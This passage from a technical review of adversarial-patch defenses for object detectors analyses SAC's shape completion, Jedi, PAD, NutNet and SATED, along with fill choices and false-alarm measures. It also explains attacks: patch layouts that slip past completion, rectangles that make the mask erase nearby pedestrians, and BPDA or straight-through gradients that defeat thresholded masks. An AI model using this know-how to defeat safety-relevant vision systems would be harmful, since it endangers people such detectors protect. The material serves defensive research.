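Here $\hat M_{PS}$ is the raw mask from the segmenter, $M$ is the true mask, and $\|M\|_H$ is the number of pixels in the patch. The right-hand side means that the completed mask is 1 wherever the true mask is 1, so the fill step removes the whole patch.

If the patch is known to measure $s$ by $s$ pixels, the algorithm compares the raw mask with every $s$ by $s$ square in the image and covers all the squares whose distance from the raw mask is at most $\gamma s^2$. If the segmenter's error is within this limit, the true patch is one of those squares, so the completed mask contains it. No smaller mask would give the same guarantee, because any of those squares might be the patch.

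If the size is unknown, the algorithm does this for several sizes and combines the results. Liu and colleagues used 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels on COCO, and the same sizes except 125 on xView. The guarantee requires the true size to be on the list. The 125-pixel squares would often cover a 110-pixel patch, but without a guarantee.

### Computing the mask quickly

A 500-by-500-pixel image has 160,801 possible positions for a 100-pixel square. Counting the marked pixels separately at each position would take about 1.6 billion look-ups. Liu and colleagues avoid this with cumulative sums, which make the running time proportional to the number of pixels in the image, whatever the patch size.

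Let $T$ be the number of marked pixels in the whole raw mask and $I$ the number inside a given square. The square and the raw mask differ at the $s^2-I$ unmarked pixels inside the square and the $T-I$ marked pixels outside it, so

$$d_H=s^2+T-2I$$

Only $I$ depends on the square's position. The algorithm first builds a table $C$ in which $C(i,j)$ is the number of marked pixels in the first $i$ rows and first $j$ columns. For a square with its top-left corner at $(i,j)$, four entries give the count:

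$$I=C(i{+}s{-}1,\,j{+}s{-}1)-C(i{-}1,\,j{+}s{-}1)-C(i{+}s{-}1,\,j{-}1)+C(i{-}1,\,j{-}1)$$

The first entry counts everything above and to the left of the square's bottom-right corner. Subtracting the next two removes the strips above the square and to its left, and adding the last restores the area where the two strips overlap.

The algorithm then makes a second map with a 1 at the top-left corner of every square within the limit. A pixel belongs in the completed mask if the $s$ by $s$ block with that pixel at its bottom-right corner contains at least one 1. A second cumulative sum gives the number of 1s in each block with four look-ups.

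Under the distance formula, a square is within the limit only if $2I-T\ge(1-\gamma)s^2$. Since $\gamma$ is always below 1, the square must contain more than half of all the marked pixels in the image, a consequence that Liu and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose an image has two patches of 100 by 100 pixels and the segmenter marks both perfectly. Each patch contains exactly half of the marked pixels, so no square passes and the completed mask is empty. If one patch is larger, the algorithm covers only that one. Liu and colleagues assume a single patch per image, but Zheng and colleagues attach a hiding patch to every labeled person, so many of their images have several.

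### Raising gamma until a mask appears

If $\gamma$ is too low, no square is close enough to the raw mask and the algorithm returns nothing. If it is too high, the algorithm masks a large area around the patch. At $\gamma=1$ it would mask the whole image even when the segmenter marked nothing, because an empty mask is at distance $s^2$ from every square.

Liu and colleagues therefore start low and raise the limit in steps:

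$$\gamma_t=1-\alpha\beta^{\,t-1},\qquad t=1,\dots,T_{\max}$$

With their settings, $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.7$ and 15 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.37, 0.559, 0.691, 0.784 and so on up to 0.994. At each step the algorithm tries all the sizes. It returns the first mask that isn't empty, and if all 15 steps give an empty mask, it treats the image as clean.

They chose these settings from 48 combinations, using adaptive attacks on 200 validation images from xView. The detector's mAP on clean images was 23.0 or 23.1 with every combination, but with patches of 50 by 50 pixels it ranged from 12.7 to 19.2. The worst combination stopped raising the limit at 0.41, while the chosen one, which tied for the best, raises it almost to 1. Under attack, then, the segmenter must sometimes mark so little of the patch that no square comes close to the raw mask, and a search that ends early leaves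 those patches in the image.

A search that continues almost to 1 responds to very weak evidence. At the fifteenth step, a two-by-two cluster of marked pixels is enough if the rest of the raw mask is empty. The algorithm then covers every 25-by-25-pixel square that contains the whole cluster, producing a 48-by-48-pixel region. The steady score on clean images suggests that such stray clusters rarely did much harm on xView.

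### Two patches, worked through

The two cases below show when completion works. They are hand calculations from the published algorithm with the COCO sizes, not experiments by Liu and colleagues. In both, the patch is 100 by 100 pixels and the segmenter marks nothing outside it.

In the first case the segmenter misses 30% of the patch, evenly spread, so it marks 7,000 pixels. The true square is at distance 3,000, or 0.30 of its area. The nearest 125-pixel square is at 0.55 of its area, and the nearest 75-pixel square is at 0.84. No square passes at $\gamma=0.1$, so the search moves on to 0.37, which accepts a 100-pixel square up to distance 3,700.

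Each pixel the square moves sideways removes 70 marked pixels from it, so a shift of $k$ pixels raises the distance to $3{,}000+140k$. A shift of 5 pixels gives exactly 3,700 and still passes. The completed mask therefore covers the whole patch with a 5-pixel margin on each side, trimmed slightly at the corners because a diagonal shift loses marked pixels in both directions. The mask has 12,040 pixels, about 20% more than the patch.

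A perfect raw mask gives the same 5-pixel margin. The search then stops at 0.1, which allows a square at a distance of up to 1,000, and each pixel of sideways movement adds 200. Missing 30% of the patch evenly therefore doesn't weaken the defense. Completion also restores missing border strips, which hardening tends not to fix. If the segmenter misses a strip up to 10 pixels wide along one edge, the patch still passes at the first step.

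In the second case the segmenter marks only one clean block of 25 by 25 pixels inside the patch. A 25-pixel square placed on this block is at distance 0, so the search stops at a threshold of 0.1. Each pixel of horizontal or vertical shift adds 50 to the distance, or 0.08 of the square's area, so a one-pixel shift passes and a two-pixel shift fails. A diagonal shift of one pixel in each direction gives 0.157 and also fails. The completed mask is the block plus a one-pixel strip on each side, or $625+4\times25=725$ pixels, about 7% of the patch. The other 9,275 patch pixels stay in the image.

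The true mask is at distance $10{,}000-625=9{,}375$, which is 0.94 of the patch's area. If the search had continued, squares 100 pixels wide would have passed at the ninth step, where the limit is 0.948. But many such squares contain the block, and together they cover more than 30,000 pixels, about three times the area of the patch.

The arrangement of the marked pixels matters as much as their number. If the same 625 pixels were scattered evenly over the patch, no small square would match them. The search would continue to the ninth step, and the completed mask would cover the whole patch with a margin of up to 8 pixels. An attacker who can hide most but not all of a patch from the segmenter would therefore do best to leave a small, solid square visible.

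Liu and colleagues do not report an attack that targets this weakness, but they do report that patches optimized against SAC with completion have more structured noise than patches optimized against the segmenter alone, whose noise spreads over the whole square. This suggests that the optimizer responds to the geometry of the completion step, but it does not show that the optimizer found the weakness.

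### A guarantee about the mask, not about the patch

The second case does not contradict the guarantee, which holds for a fixed $\gamma$. With the search added, completion is guaranteed to cover the patch only if the segmenter's error is within the limit at which the search stops. In the second case, the error was 0.94 and the search stopped at 0.1. The defender can't check this condition at run time without knowing the true mask.

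A certificate such as PatchCleanser's holds whatever colors the attacker chooses, while SAC's guarantee depends on the raw mask, which the attacker influences. A color patch of 100 by 100 pixels gives the attacker 30,000 values to set, and the segmenter's training does not limit how much error they can cause. Turning the guarantee into a certificate would require a proof that no choice of colors at any location raises the mask's error above the guarantee's limit. It would also require showing that the detector is still right after the fill step covers the patch, since the patch may lie over the object. The certified defense ObjectSeeker, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, avoids the problem by masking the image without prior knowledge of where the patch is.

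The evidence for SAC's completion step is therefore empirical. Its gains under adaptive attack on COCO and xView show that completion could often repair the hardened segmenter's errors.

### Patches that are not square

An attacker can use a patch that isn't square. Suppose a patch measures 200 by 50 pixels, the same area as before, and the segmenter marks it perfectly. A 100-pixel square can contain at most half of the marked pixels, so it never passes, and smaller squares contain even fewer. With the xView sizes, completion would therefore return an empty mask. With the COCO sizes, 125-pixel squares pass at the sixth step, but together they cover about 40,000 pixels, four times the area of the patch.

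When the patch shape is unknown, Liu and colleagues therefore use the union of the raw and completed masks, $\hat M=\hat M_{PS}\cup\hat M_{SC}$. The segmenter classifies each pixel separately and assumes no patch shape, so its raw mask remains useful when the squares don't fit. With the union, the fill step removes at least every pixel the segmenter marked. This also helps with the two equal patches described earlier, because their raw mask remains even when the completed one is empty.

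If the segmenter marks a patch correctly along with a few stray pixels elsewhere, completion alone discards the stray pixels, but the union keeps them. The union also doesn't restore the guarantee, because if the segmenter misses part of a long rectangle, the squares may not reach the missing part. Liu and colleagues still found that SAC remained effective against several other shapes, including circles and triangles, though the masks were sometimes larger than the patches.

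### Learning the shape instead

A completion step can also learn what patches look like from example masks. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) finds fragments of a patch with a fixed statistic, then uses a small neural network to extend them into a full mask.

The statistic is Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value $k$. It is 0 for a window of a single color and 8 for one in which 256 values occur equally often. Optimized patches vary a lot within a small area. Tarchoun and colleagues compared crops of 50 by 50 pixels and found that the mean entropy of patches was about 30% higher than that of natural images, though the two distributions overlapped slightly. When they optimized a patch starting from a uniform image, its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and came close to that of random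 noise.

Jedi slides a window over the image to make a map of local entropy, then discards everything below a threshold:

$$t=\mu_{clean}+(w_{tolerance}+w_{image})\,\sigma_{clean}$$

Here $\mu_{clean}$ and $\sigma_{clean}$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in known clean images. The defender sets $w_{tolerance}$ according to how much risk is acceptable, and $w_{image}$ adjusts the threshold to each image. Tarchoun and colleagues found that no fixed threshold suited all images, because an image of a forest has far more entropy than one of a clear sky.

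The remaining areas are usually fragments, some on the patch and some on natural edges. Fragments on edges tend to be scattered, so Jedi first removes scattered clusters. It then passes the rest to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds an output from them. Jedi's autoencoder has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks with the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches to turn incomplete maps into whole patch regions. According to pseudo-code in *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting several patches in one image, Jedi applies a second threshold to the autoencoder's output before it repaints the region.

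Tarchoun and colleagues measured localization as the share of patches whose predicted mask had an IoU above 0.5 with the true mask. Jujutsu is another defense that looks for patches in saliency maps.

| Images | Jedi | Local gradient smoothing | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.20% | 44.50% | 10.85% |
| PASCAL VOC | 90.71% | 34.30% | 19.22% |
| CASIA, indoor scenes of people | 93.49% | 57.25% | not applicable |
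| INRIA, outdoor scenes of people | 38.80% | 73.11% | not applicable |

The INRIA result is far below the 85.3% to 93.5% range given for Jedi in the paper's conclusion. The table lists the patches in that row as naturalistic, which may explain part of the drop. The scenery is another likely cause, since Tarchoun and colleagues chose INRIA as a high-entropy outdoor setting, and a busy background leaves the method less contrast to use. Jedi also recovered less detection performance on INRIA. On CASIA, it raised the AP for people under attack from 39.60 to 88.21, close to the clean score of 91.47. On INRIA, the AP rose from 12.17 to 28.03, with a clean score of 53.22. These figures cover the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much the autoencoder contributes beyond the entropy map.

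SAC assumes the patch is a square from a short list, so anyone can calculate which raw masks it will repair. Jedi's autoencoder learns patch shapes from its training masks, which can include shapes other than squares, and it doesn't require one region to hold most of the marked pixels. But no condition on the fragments guarantees that the output covers the patch, and the autoencoder's response to a lone 25-pixel fragment depends on its training. An attacker can also try to keep the patch's entropy low so that few fragments reach the autoencoder.

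Tarchoun and colleagues also compared Jedi with PatchCleanser on ImageNet. Jedi kept 64.36% accuracy under attack. With a coarse grid of masks, which took about as long to run as Jedi, PatchCleanser kept 56.97% and could certify only 4.87%. With a finer grid it kept 64.00% but took about ten times as long as Jedi.

A defense can also clean up its mask without assuming any shape. *PAD* (2024) sets a separate threshold for each image's map of suspicious regions and then applies opening and closing operations. Opening shrinks the marked regions and grows them back, which removes isolated dots and thin bridges between regions. Closing grows them first and shrinks them back, which fills small holes. These operations work equally well on a circle and a square, but they only repair small defects. If the mask covered only a clean block of 25 by 25 pixels inside a larger patch, they would leave it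 unchanged, because the block contains no sign that the patch continues.

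## Erasing or refilling the marked region, and the cost of false alarms

After shape completion, the fill step replaces every pixel under the mask, including any part of the real scene that the localizer marked by mistake. The defense itself can therefore damage the image.

### What to put in place of the patch

SAC fills the mask with black, which takes almost no computation. But few photographs contain a solid black square, so the filled image still differs from the detector's training images. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks would improve its scores on filled images. The defender would then have to retrain every detector, which SAC otherwise doesn't require.

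Other defenses fill the region with a neutral color. PatchZero uses the dataset's mean color because image models usually subtract that mean from every pixel before the first layer, so the filled region enters the network as zeros. Black would enter as roughly −2 with the usual ImageNet constants. NutNet, a defense that marks the parts of an image its autoencoder fails to reconstruct, uses a gray of 128 in each color channel. Detectors often pad images with a constant value to make them fit the input size, so a constant gray area should resemble inputs they were trained on.

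Inpainting replaces the patch with plausible scenery. Jedi works inward from the edge of the mask, setting each pixel to a weighted sum of pixels outside the mask. DIFFender repaints the region with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, guided by a text prompt. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, DIFFender took about 12 seconds per image to find and repaint patches, and NutNet took 71 milliseconds.

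Zheng and colleagues ran nine defenses with black, gray and inpainted fills and compared AP for detecting people. Black did better than gray, and inpainting results varied by defense. Overall, the choice of fill mattered much less than the choice of localizer. They conclude that slow, faithful restoration is unnecessary because the aim is to remove the patch, not recover the original pixels. They don't explain why black beat gray, a result that goes against the argument for neutral fills.

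Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *False Positives Matter*. Their defense, SATED, repaints patches with a text-guided generative model. They also tested it with a black fill and with Navier–Stokes inpainting, an older method that extends the surrounding image into the masked area. The table gives the detector's mAP under five patches.

| Fill | OBJ | P1 | P2 | P3 | T-SEA |
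|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| Navier–Stokes inpainting | 88.8 | 79.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| Text-guided repainting | 91.4 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 80.8 |

Navier–Stokes inpainting did better than a black fill on two patches and worse on three, which fits the benchmark's mixed result. Text-guided repainting did better than black every time, by 1.5 to 13.3 points. This may differ from the benchmark's result because a better fill helps only where the localizer has found the patch. SATED finds most patches, while several defenses in the benchmark leave much of the patch in place whatever the fill.

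SATED's repainting model also gets information that the other fills lack, through a prompt that a language model writes. In one published example, the prompt is an instruction to remove flower-like patches from four people. Because the prompt mentions people, the repainting model can draw clothing where the patches were.

### What no fill can recover

No fill can recover the pixels beneath a patch that lies on an object. Liu and colleagues point out that blacking out a patch loses no image content when the patch completely covers what is under it, as a printed patch does. A faint digital patch leaves some of the original content visible, and a black fill removes that content too. They suggest reconstructing the content in such cases.

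*ObjectSeeker* (2022), which presents a certified defense of the same name, excludes patches that cover a whole object, because even a person could not detect a completely hidden object. A diffusion model can draw a torso where the patch was, but that torso comes from its training data and prompt.

Xu and colleagues used perfect masks to measure how much accuracy is lost when part of an object is covered. On PASCAL VOC, about three-quarters of the AP that PatchZero lost under the non-adaptive attack was due to the covered pixels rather than errors in the mask. With a perfect mask, AP fell by 10% under the usual rule for a correct box and by 16%, from 52.6 to 44.4, when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.75. A detector can often find a partly covered object but has more trouble locating its edges.

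Zheng and colleagues found that defenses located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well against them. A larger patch leaves less of the person visible to the detector, even if the mask is right.

### The cost on images without a patch

Zheng and colleagues also ran each defense on images without patches. The table shows those scores beside the scores under hiding attacks, all as AP for people. The last column gives the lowest score across all combinations of detector and attack method. The Zmask defense looks for unusually strong activations inside the network.

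| Defense | Clean images | Hiding attacks, average | Hiding attacks, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | not reported |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
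| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which were trained on example patches, barely lower detection scores on clean images. They mark little that doesn't resemble their training patches, which probably also explains why SAC and Ad-YOLO miss so many patches. The other defenses look for anything unusual, such as busy texture, which normal scenes also contain. The drop in clean score also depends on the detector. DIFFender lowered DDETR's clean score by 15.9 points, and NutNet lowered YOLOv7's by 8.4.

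Aggressive marking does not guarantee robustness, since DIFFender had the lowest score on clean images and also the lowest average under attack. NutNet scored 0.6 points higher than NAPGuard on average under attack but 3.3 points lower on clean images. If we treat AP as if it could be averaged across images, NutNet scores higher overall only when more than roughly 85% of images contain a patch.

But an attacker will choose the most effective patch available. With DDETR, where both defenses had their lowest scores, NutNet was 8.9 points ahead under the worst attack and 5.9 behind on clean images. Its average score is therefore higher only if more than about 40% of images contain such patches. Few cameras encounter patches that often, so the case for NutNet depends on whether missing a person during an attack is worse than missing one on a normal day.

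A defense that loses little accuracy on clean digital images can still raise false alarms in physical tests. PAD lost only 1.3 points on clean digital images and was among the best defenses on digital images overall, but Zheng and colleagues found that many defenses surpassed it in tests with printed patches. PAD still found the patches, but it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. It looks for regions that differ from their surroundings in content and texture, and a person in front of a wall can fit that description.

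Some tests don't measure false alarms. Zheng and colleagues took images without people, added patches that imitate a person, and measured the AP for "person", so a lower score meant a better defense. PAD and NutNet scored 0.0 with all six detectors. A defense that blacked out the whole image would also have scored 0.0, because the images contained no people to erase.

### Why the best localizer was not the best defense

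In the benchmark, NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best by a wide margin. NutNet's masks were average, but it had the lowest attack success rate and the highest average AP. The table compares NAPGuard and NutNet on five attacks. Zheng and colleagues calculated the IoU by pooling the pixels of all images. GNAP and DM-NAP make naturalistic patches.

| Attack | AP, no defense | NAPGuard, IoU | NAPGuard, AP | NutNet, IoU | NutNet, AP |
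|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 77.18 | 79.21 | 18.05 | 68.03 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 65.18 | 74.36 | 20.80 | 72.32 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 49.23 | 68.20 | 43.79 | 80.16 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 10.59 | 81.26 | 38.86 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 35.01 | 74.01 | 13.04 | 81.32 |

Against T-SEA, defenses with more accurate masks also protected better. Against AdvPatch, however, NAPGuard's IoU was three times NutNet's, but its AP was only 2 points higher. Against DM-NAP, NAPGuard's IoU was more than twice NutNet's, but its AP was 7 points lower.

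This can happen because IoU counts a missed patch pixel and a wrongly marked background pixel as equal errors, though they affect a detector differently. Suppose a patch has 10,000 pixels. A localizer that marks 7,000 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 0.70 but leaves 3,000 patch pixels in the image. A localizer that marks the whole patch plus 20,000 pixels of empty pavement has an IoU of 0.33 and leaves none. The larger mask probably protects the detector better, though it might not if the extra pixels covered a person instead of pavement.

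The two defenses may also fail in different ways. NAPGuard draws a box around a patch or misses it entirely, and a missed patch keeps its full effect. NutNet checks the image in pieces, so it can erase part of a patch even when it doesn't detect the whole, and that may be enough to disrupt the pattern.

Zheng and colleagues suggest checking whether a localizer marks too much by comparing its pooled IoU with its IoU averaged over images. The pooled score was lower for PAD, which marks large areas of background, and higher for SAC, which makes small masks. But it was also higher for NutNet, which they say tends to mistake background for patches, so counting the wrongly marked pixels directly is more reliable.

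### Counting false alarms

Jing and Wang had also worked on *PAD*, which introduced a measure called patch localization recall. It counts a patch as found if the mask covers at least half of it. The same paper acknowledges that a mask with the widest possible coverage could score well. Jing and colleagues keep this rule and add measures of what else the mask covers. The main one is the share of all marked pixels that are not patch:

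$$FPR_{pixel}=\frac{\sum_i |Pred_i\setminus GT_i|}{\sum_i |Pred_i|}$$

$Pred_i$ is the predicted mask for image $i$ and $GT_i$ is the true one. The denominator counts only marked pixels, so a large image can't make the errors look small. A second measure is the share of images with noticeable false alarms, defined as those with more than 10% as many wrongly marked pixels as correctly marked ones. The other reported measures are how much of each found patch the mask covers, and the IoU and precision averaged over images.

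The table gives four of these measures, in percent, for a flower-like patch on images of pedestrians.

| Defense | Marked pixels that are not patch | Images with false alarms | Patches found | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3.44 | 5.90 | 4.11 | 3.26 |
| Jedi | 80.06 | 14.58 | 5.19 | 1.64 |
| PAD | 61.53 | 87.50 | 55.19 | 27.89 |
| NutNet | 63.61 | 99.65 | 85.42 | 37.74 |
| SATED | 1.35 | 1.04 | 84.82 | 83.77 |

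SAC has few false alarms here because it marks almost nothing. Most of what PAD and NutNet erase is not patch, and they wrongly erase faces and shop windows. Detection scores barely reflect these errors. With Faster R-CNN, PAD's mAP averaged 87.0 over eleven patches, compared with 69.5 for no defense. An operator who needs the images for anything besides finding pedestrians would notice the damage.

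### SATED

SATED combines three pretrained models, none of them trained on patches. Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, is given a written description of patches as limited in area, meant to mislead a model, and different from the scene in meaning and style. It scans the whole image for candidates, then compares each one with its surroundings and reconsiders those that belong there. It outputs an explanation, a box and point for each patch, and a repainting prompt. Segment Anything 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, turns the boxes and points into a mask, and the image generator FLUX.1-fill repaints the masked area.

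Jing and colleagues tested SATED against eleven patches with Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8n and DETR. With SATED, the detectors' mAP was always between 88.1 and 96.7, and on clean images it was never more than 0.3 points below the undefended detector's. Against the patch they call P1, YOLOv8n's mAP was 68.5 with no defense, 70.7 with PAD and 90.6 with SATED. On APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, SATED cut the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.25%, close to the 2.17% of a SAC model trained on such photographs. For a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, SATED raised mean IoU from 40.63 to 52.83 under attack by patches of 300 by 600 pixels, while the best other defense reached 50.19.

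Jing and colleagues credit SATED's low false-alarm rate to the step that relates each candidate to its surroundings. Removing that step raised the share of wrongly marked pixels from 2.51% to 6.73% for one patch and from 3.70% to 4.42% for another. Even without that step, SATED had far fewer false alarms than PAD or NutNet, so most of its advantage must come from the language model's first scan.

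Their results also conflict with the benchmark's, where NutNet was the best defense. In their tests with Faster R-CNN, NutNet's mAP averaged 69.2 over the eleven patches, slightly below the score with no defense. The patches and images differed, and the NutNet settings may have differed too, so defense rankings from one test set don't reliably carry over to another.

The only evidence on adaptive attacks is one sentence in which Jing and colleagues report that they designed an attack on SATED and that it had almost no effect. They don't describe the attack or give a number. One natural test would be a patch that fits the scene, such as a plausible print on a T-shirt, since SATED's description of patches relies on them looking out of place.

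### Making the defense erase a real object

Attackers could try to cause false alarms instead of hiding the patch. If they made the localizer mark a nearby pedestrian, the fill step would remove that person from the image. No published study appears to have tested this attack.

Existing adaptive attacks could accidentally make the localizer mark a pedestrian, because erasing the pedestrian raises the detector's loss, provided that a useful gradient passes through the fill step. The PatchZero results are weak evidence that this doesn't happen. When Xu and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline on RESISC-45, background made up no more of the mask than under the non-adaptive attack. But each of those aerial images has one label for the whole scene, so there was no single object to erase. Self-adversarial training should also help, because its loss penalizes both wrongly marked background and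 missed patch pixels.

Shape completion may be easier to exploit, because the attacker only needs a patch that the segmenter detects easily and doesn't have to optimize against the segmenter. In the earlier example of a 200-by-50-pixel patch, SAC's squares covered four times the patch's area even though the raw mask was perfect. If the patch stands upright, the completed mask extends about 75 pixels to its left and right, enough to cover a distant pedestrian on either side.

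A black rectangle at least shows that something is missing, while a generative fill could replace a pedestrian with a plausible empty street. Liu and colleagues note that SAC's mask can also serve as an attack alert, so a vehicle could treat the masked area as unknown rather than as clear road.

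## Attacking through thresholds, shape completion and filling

An adaptive attacker who uses PGD needs a gradient, but a pipeline that masks and fills the image blocks it in two places. The localizer's threshold turns a probability into a yes-or-no decision, which a small change in the probability almost never flips. The fill step then discards the pixels under the mask, so their colors have no effect on the downstream model.

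### The gradient of one masked pixel

Take a single gray pixel with value $x$, and let $s$ be the patch probability that the segmenter gives it. The mask $m$ is 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, the downstream model receives $\hat x=x(1-m)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\hat x}{dx}=(1-m)-x\,\frac{dm}{ds}\,\frac{ds}{dx}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the pixel's color. The second is the effect of the color on the mask.

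Suppose $x=0.8$, $s=0.6$ and $ds/dx=0.5$, so the patch probability falls by 0.005 when the pixel darkens by 0.01. The pixel is masked, so $1-m=0$ and the first term is 0. Moving $s$ from 0.60 to 0.595 leaves the mask at 1, so $dm/ds=0$ and the second term is also 0. The exact gradient is therefore 0, and PGD doesn't change the pixel.

But a pixel value of 0.6 would be better. If $s$ keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches 0.5 there, so the segmenter stops marking the pixel and the output jumps from 0 to 0.6. The gradient describes only tiny changes, so it contains no information about a jump 0.2 away.

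The straight-through estimator is a simple way around this. It computes the mask with the real threshold but pretends, when computing the gradient, that $dm/ds=1$. The estimate is then

$$(1-1)-0.8\times1\times0.5=-0.4$$

The minus sign correctly indicates that darkening the pixel makes the output brighter. The size of the estimate means little, but PGD uses only the sign. If the attacker wants a bright pixel in the output, 20 steps of 0.01 take $x$ from 0.8 to 0.6 and uncover the pixel.

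At the next step, the pixel is visible at $x=0.6$, so the estimate becomes $1-0.6\times0.5=0.7$ and PGD brightens the pixel to 0.61. That raises $s$ to 0.505, and the mask covers the pixel again. The attack then alternates between the two values, so an attacker should keep the best patch from the run, which may not be the last.

In a full image, the segmenter's answer at one pixel depends on many others. Let $g_q$ be the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to pixel $q$ of the filled image. For a patch pixel $p$,

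$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_p}=g_p(1-m_p)-\sum_q g_q\,x_q\,\frac{dm_q}{ds_q}\,\frac{\partial s_q}{\partial x_p}$$

With exact derivatives, the whole sum is zero. Once the mask covers the entire patch, the first term is also zero and the patch pixels stop changing, so a plain gradient attack can make progress only while part of the patch is unmasked. With a straight-through estimate, the sum stays in the gradient. Because $q$ ranges over the background as well as the patch, this gradient could also help an attacker black out a real object.

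### Replacing only the backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine ICLR 2018 defenses claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven worked by denying the attacker useful gradients. They call this shattered gradients when the cause is a non-differentiable step, such as a threshold. With attacks built for this problem, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

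"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduces Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defenses with shattered gradients. The attacker finds the step that blocks the gradient and picks a differentiable function that behaves similarly. In each iteration, the attacker runs the real defense forward to get the output and loss, then uses the derivative of the similar function in place of the missing one on the backward pass. Each update is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations than usual, but the errors tend to average out.

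The forward pass has to stay exact so that the attacker can see whether the current patch works against the real defense. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes. This failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective than BPDA against another.

The straight-through estimator is BPDA with the identity function as the substitute, though it predates BPDA. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to train networks with units that output only 0 or 1, and the derivative of such a unit is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the straight-through network had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest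 of the seven networks they compared.

They also warned that the estimate is biased. Its sign is right when the gradient passes through a single layer of such units, but not guaranteed to be right with more layers. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stayed below about 93% with the identity as the substitute in a hidden layer, while a different estimator in that layer gave more than 98%. A defense with several thresholds in a row has the same problem, so an attacker can't assume that the estimated gradient points the right way.

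### Two substitutes with the same name

Papers use "straight-through" loosely. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some authors mean a crude constant derivative and others an estimator derived from a probability model. For patch defenses, it matters more how much of the pipeline the identity function replaces in the backward pass.

The attacker can replace the whole preprocessing step, localizer included. If $g$ is the preprocessor and $f$ the downstream model, the attacker assumes that $g$ returns its input unchanged and uses

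$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

This is the gradient of the downstream model alone, computed at the filled image. The attacker can instead replace only the thresholds and compute everything else exactly, so the gradient still passes through the segmenter and carries information about how to change the mask.

The pixel from the earlier example shows how much the two differ. The table is for an attacker who wants a bright output pixel and keeps the best value found.

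| Gradient used | Value at $x=0.8$ | Where PGD moves the pixel | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | stays at 0.8 | 0 |
| Identity for the whole step | +1 | up to 1.0 | 0 |
| Identity for the threshold only | −0.4 | down to 0.6 | 0.6 |

The whole-step identity moves the pixel in the wrong direction. Brightening it raises the patch probability to 0.7, and the pixel stays under the mask. The same happens with a whole patch. As long as the mask covers it, the filled image is the same whatever colors the patch has, so the gradient is the same at every step and carries no information about the segmenter. Each pixel drifts to 0 or 1.

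Athalye and colleagues state that when the identity replaces a whole preprocessing step, the step's output must be close to its input. JPEG compression meets this condition, and the identity was enough to break that defense. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes random preprocessing that moves the image far from the original, and reports that BPDA then fails because its assumption no longer holds. Blacking out a patch also changes the image greatly, so if the identity fails against such a defense, that mainly shows that the attacker chose an unsuitable substitute.

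The rule has exceptions. Chiang and colleagues broke digital watermarking with the whole-step identity, although that defense blacks out pixels. The attack probably worked because the saliency map left enough of the patch exposed for the direct term in the formula to guide it. A segmenter that marks nearly every patch pixel does not leave enough exposed for this.

The choice of gradient probably also helps explain why local gradient smoothing withstood BPDA in tests by Naseer and colleagues, but Chiang and colleagues broke it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes it as the defense against localized attacks most resistant to BPDA.

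The attack library in *advertorch v0.1* (2019) makes the whole-step version convenient, with a wrapper that replaces an entire defense module's backward pass with that of another function. An attacker can also wrap each threshold separately, but this requires taking the defense apart. A claim that a defense survived BPDA therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker replaced and with what.

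### Identity or sigmoid at the threshold

An attacker can approximate even a single threshold in different ways. Xu and colleagues used a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, in their attacks on PatchZero. They believe the identity function used against SAC is weaker, but SAC's code wasn't public at the time and they did not compare the two.

A sigmoid can help because its slope is steepest at the threshold, so pixels that are close to leaving the mask get more weight in the gradient than pixels with probabilities near 0 or 1. The size of this advantage depends on how steep the sigmoid is. An ordinary sigmoid centered on 0.5 has a slope between 0.235 and 0.25 for every probability from 0 to 1, so it weights pixels almost equally, as the identity does.

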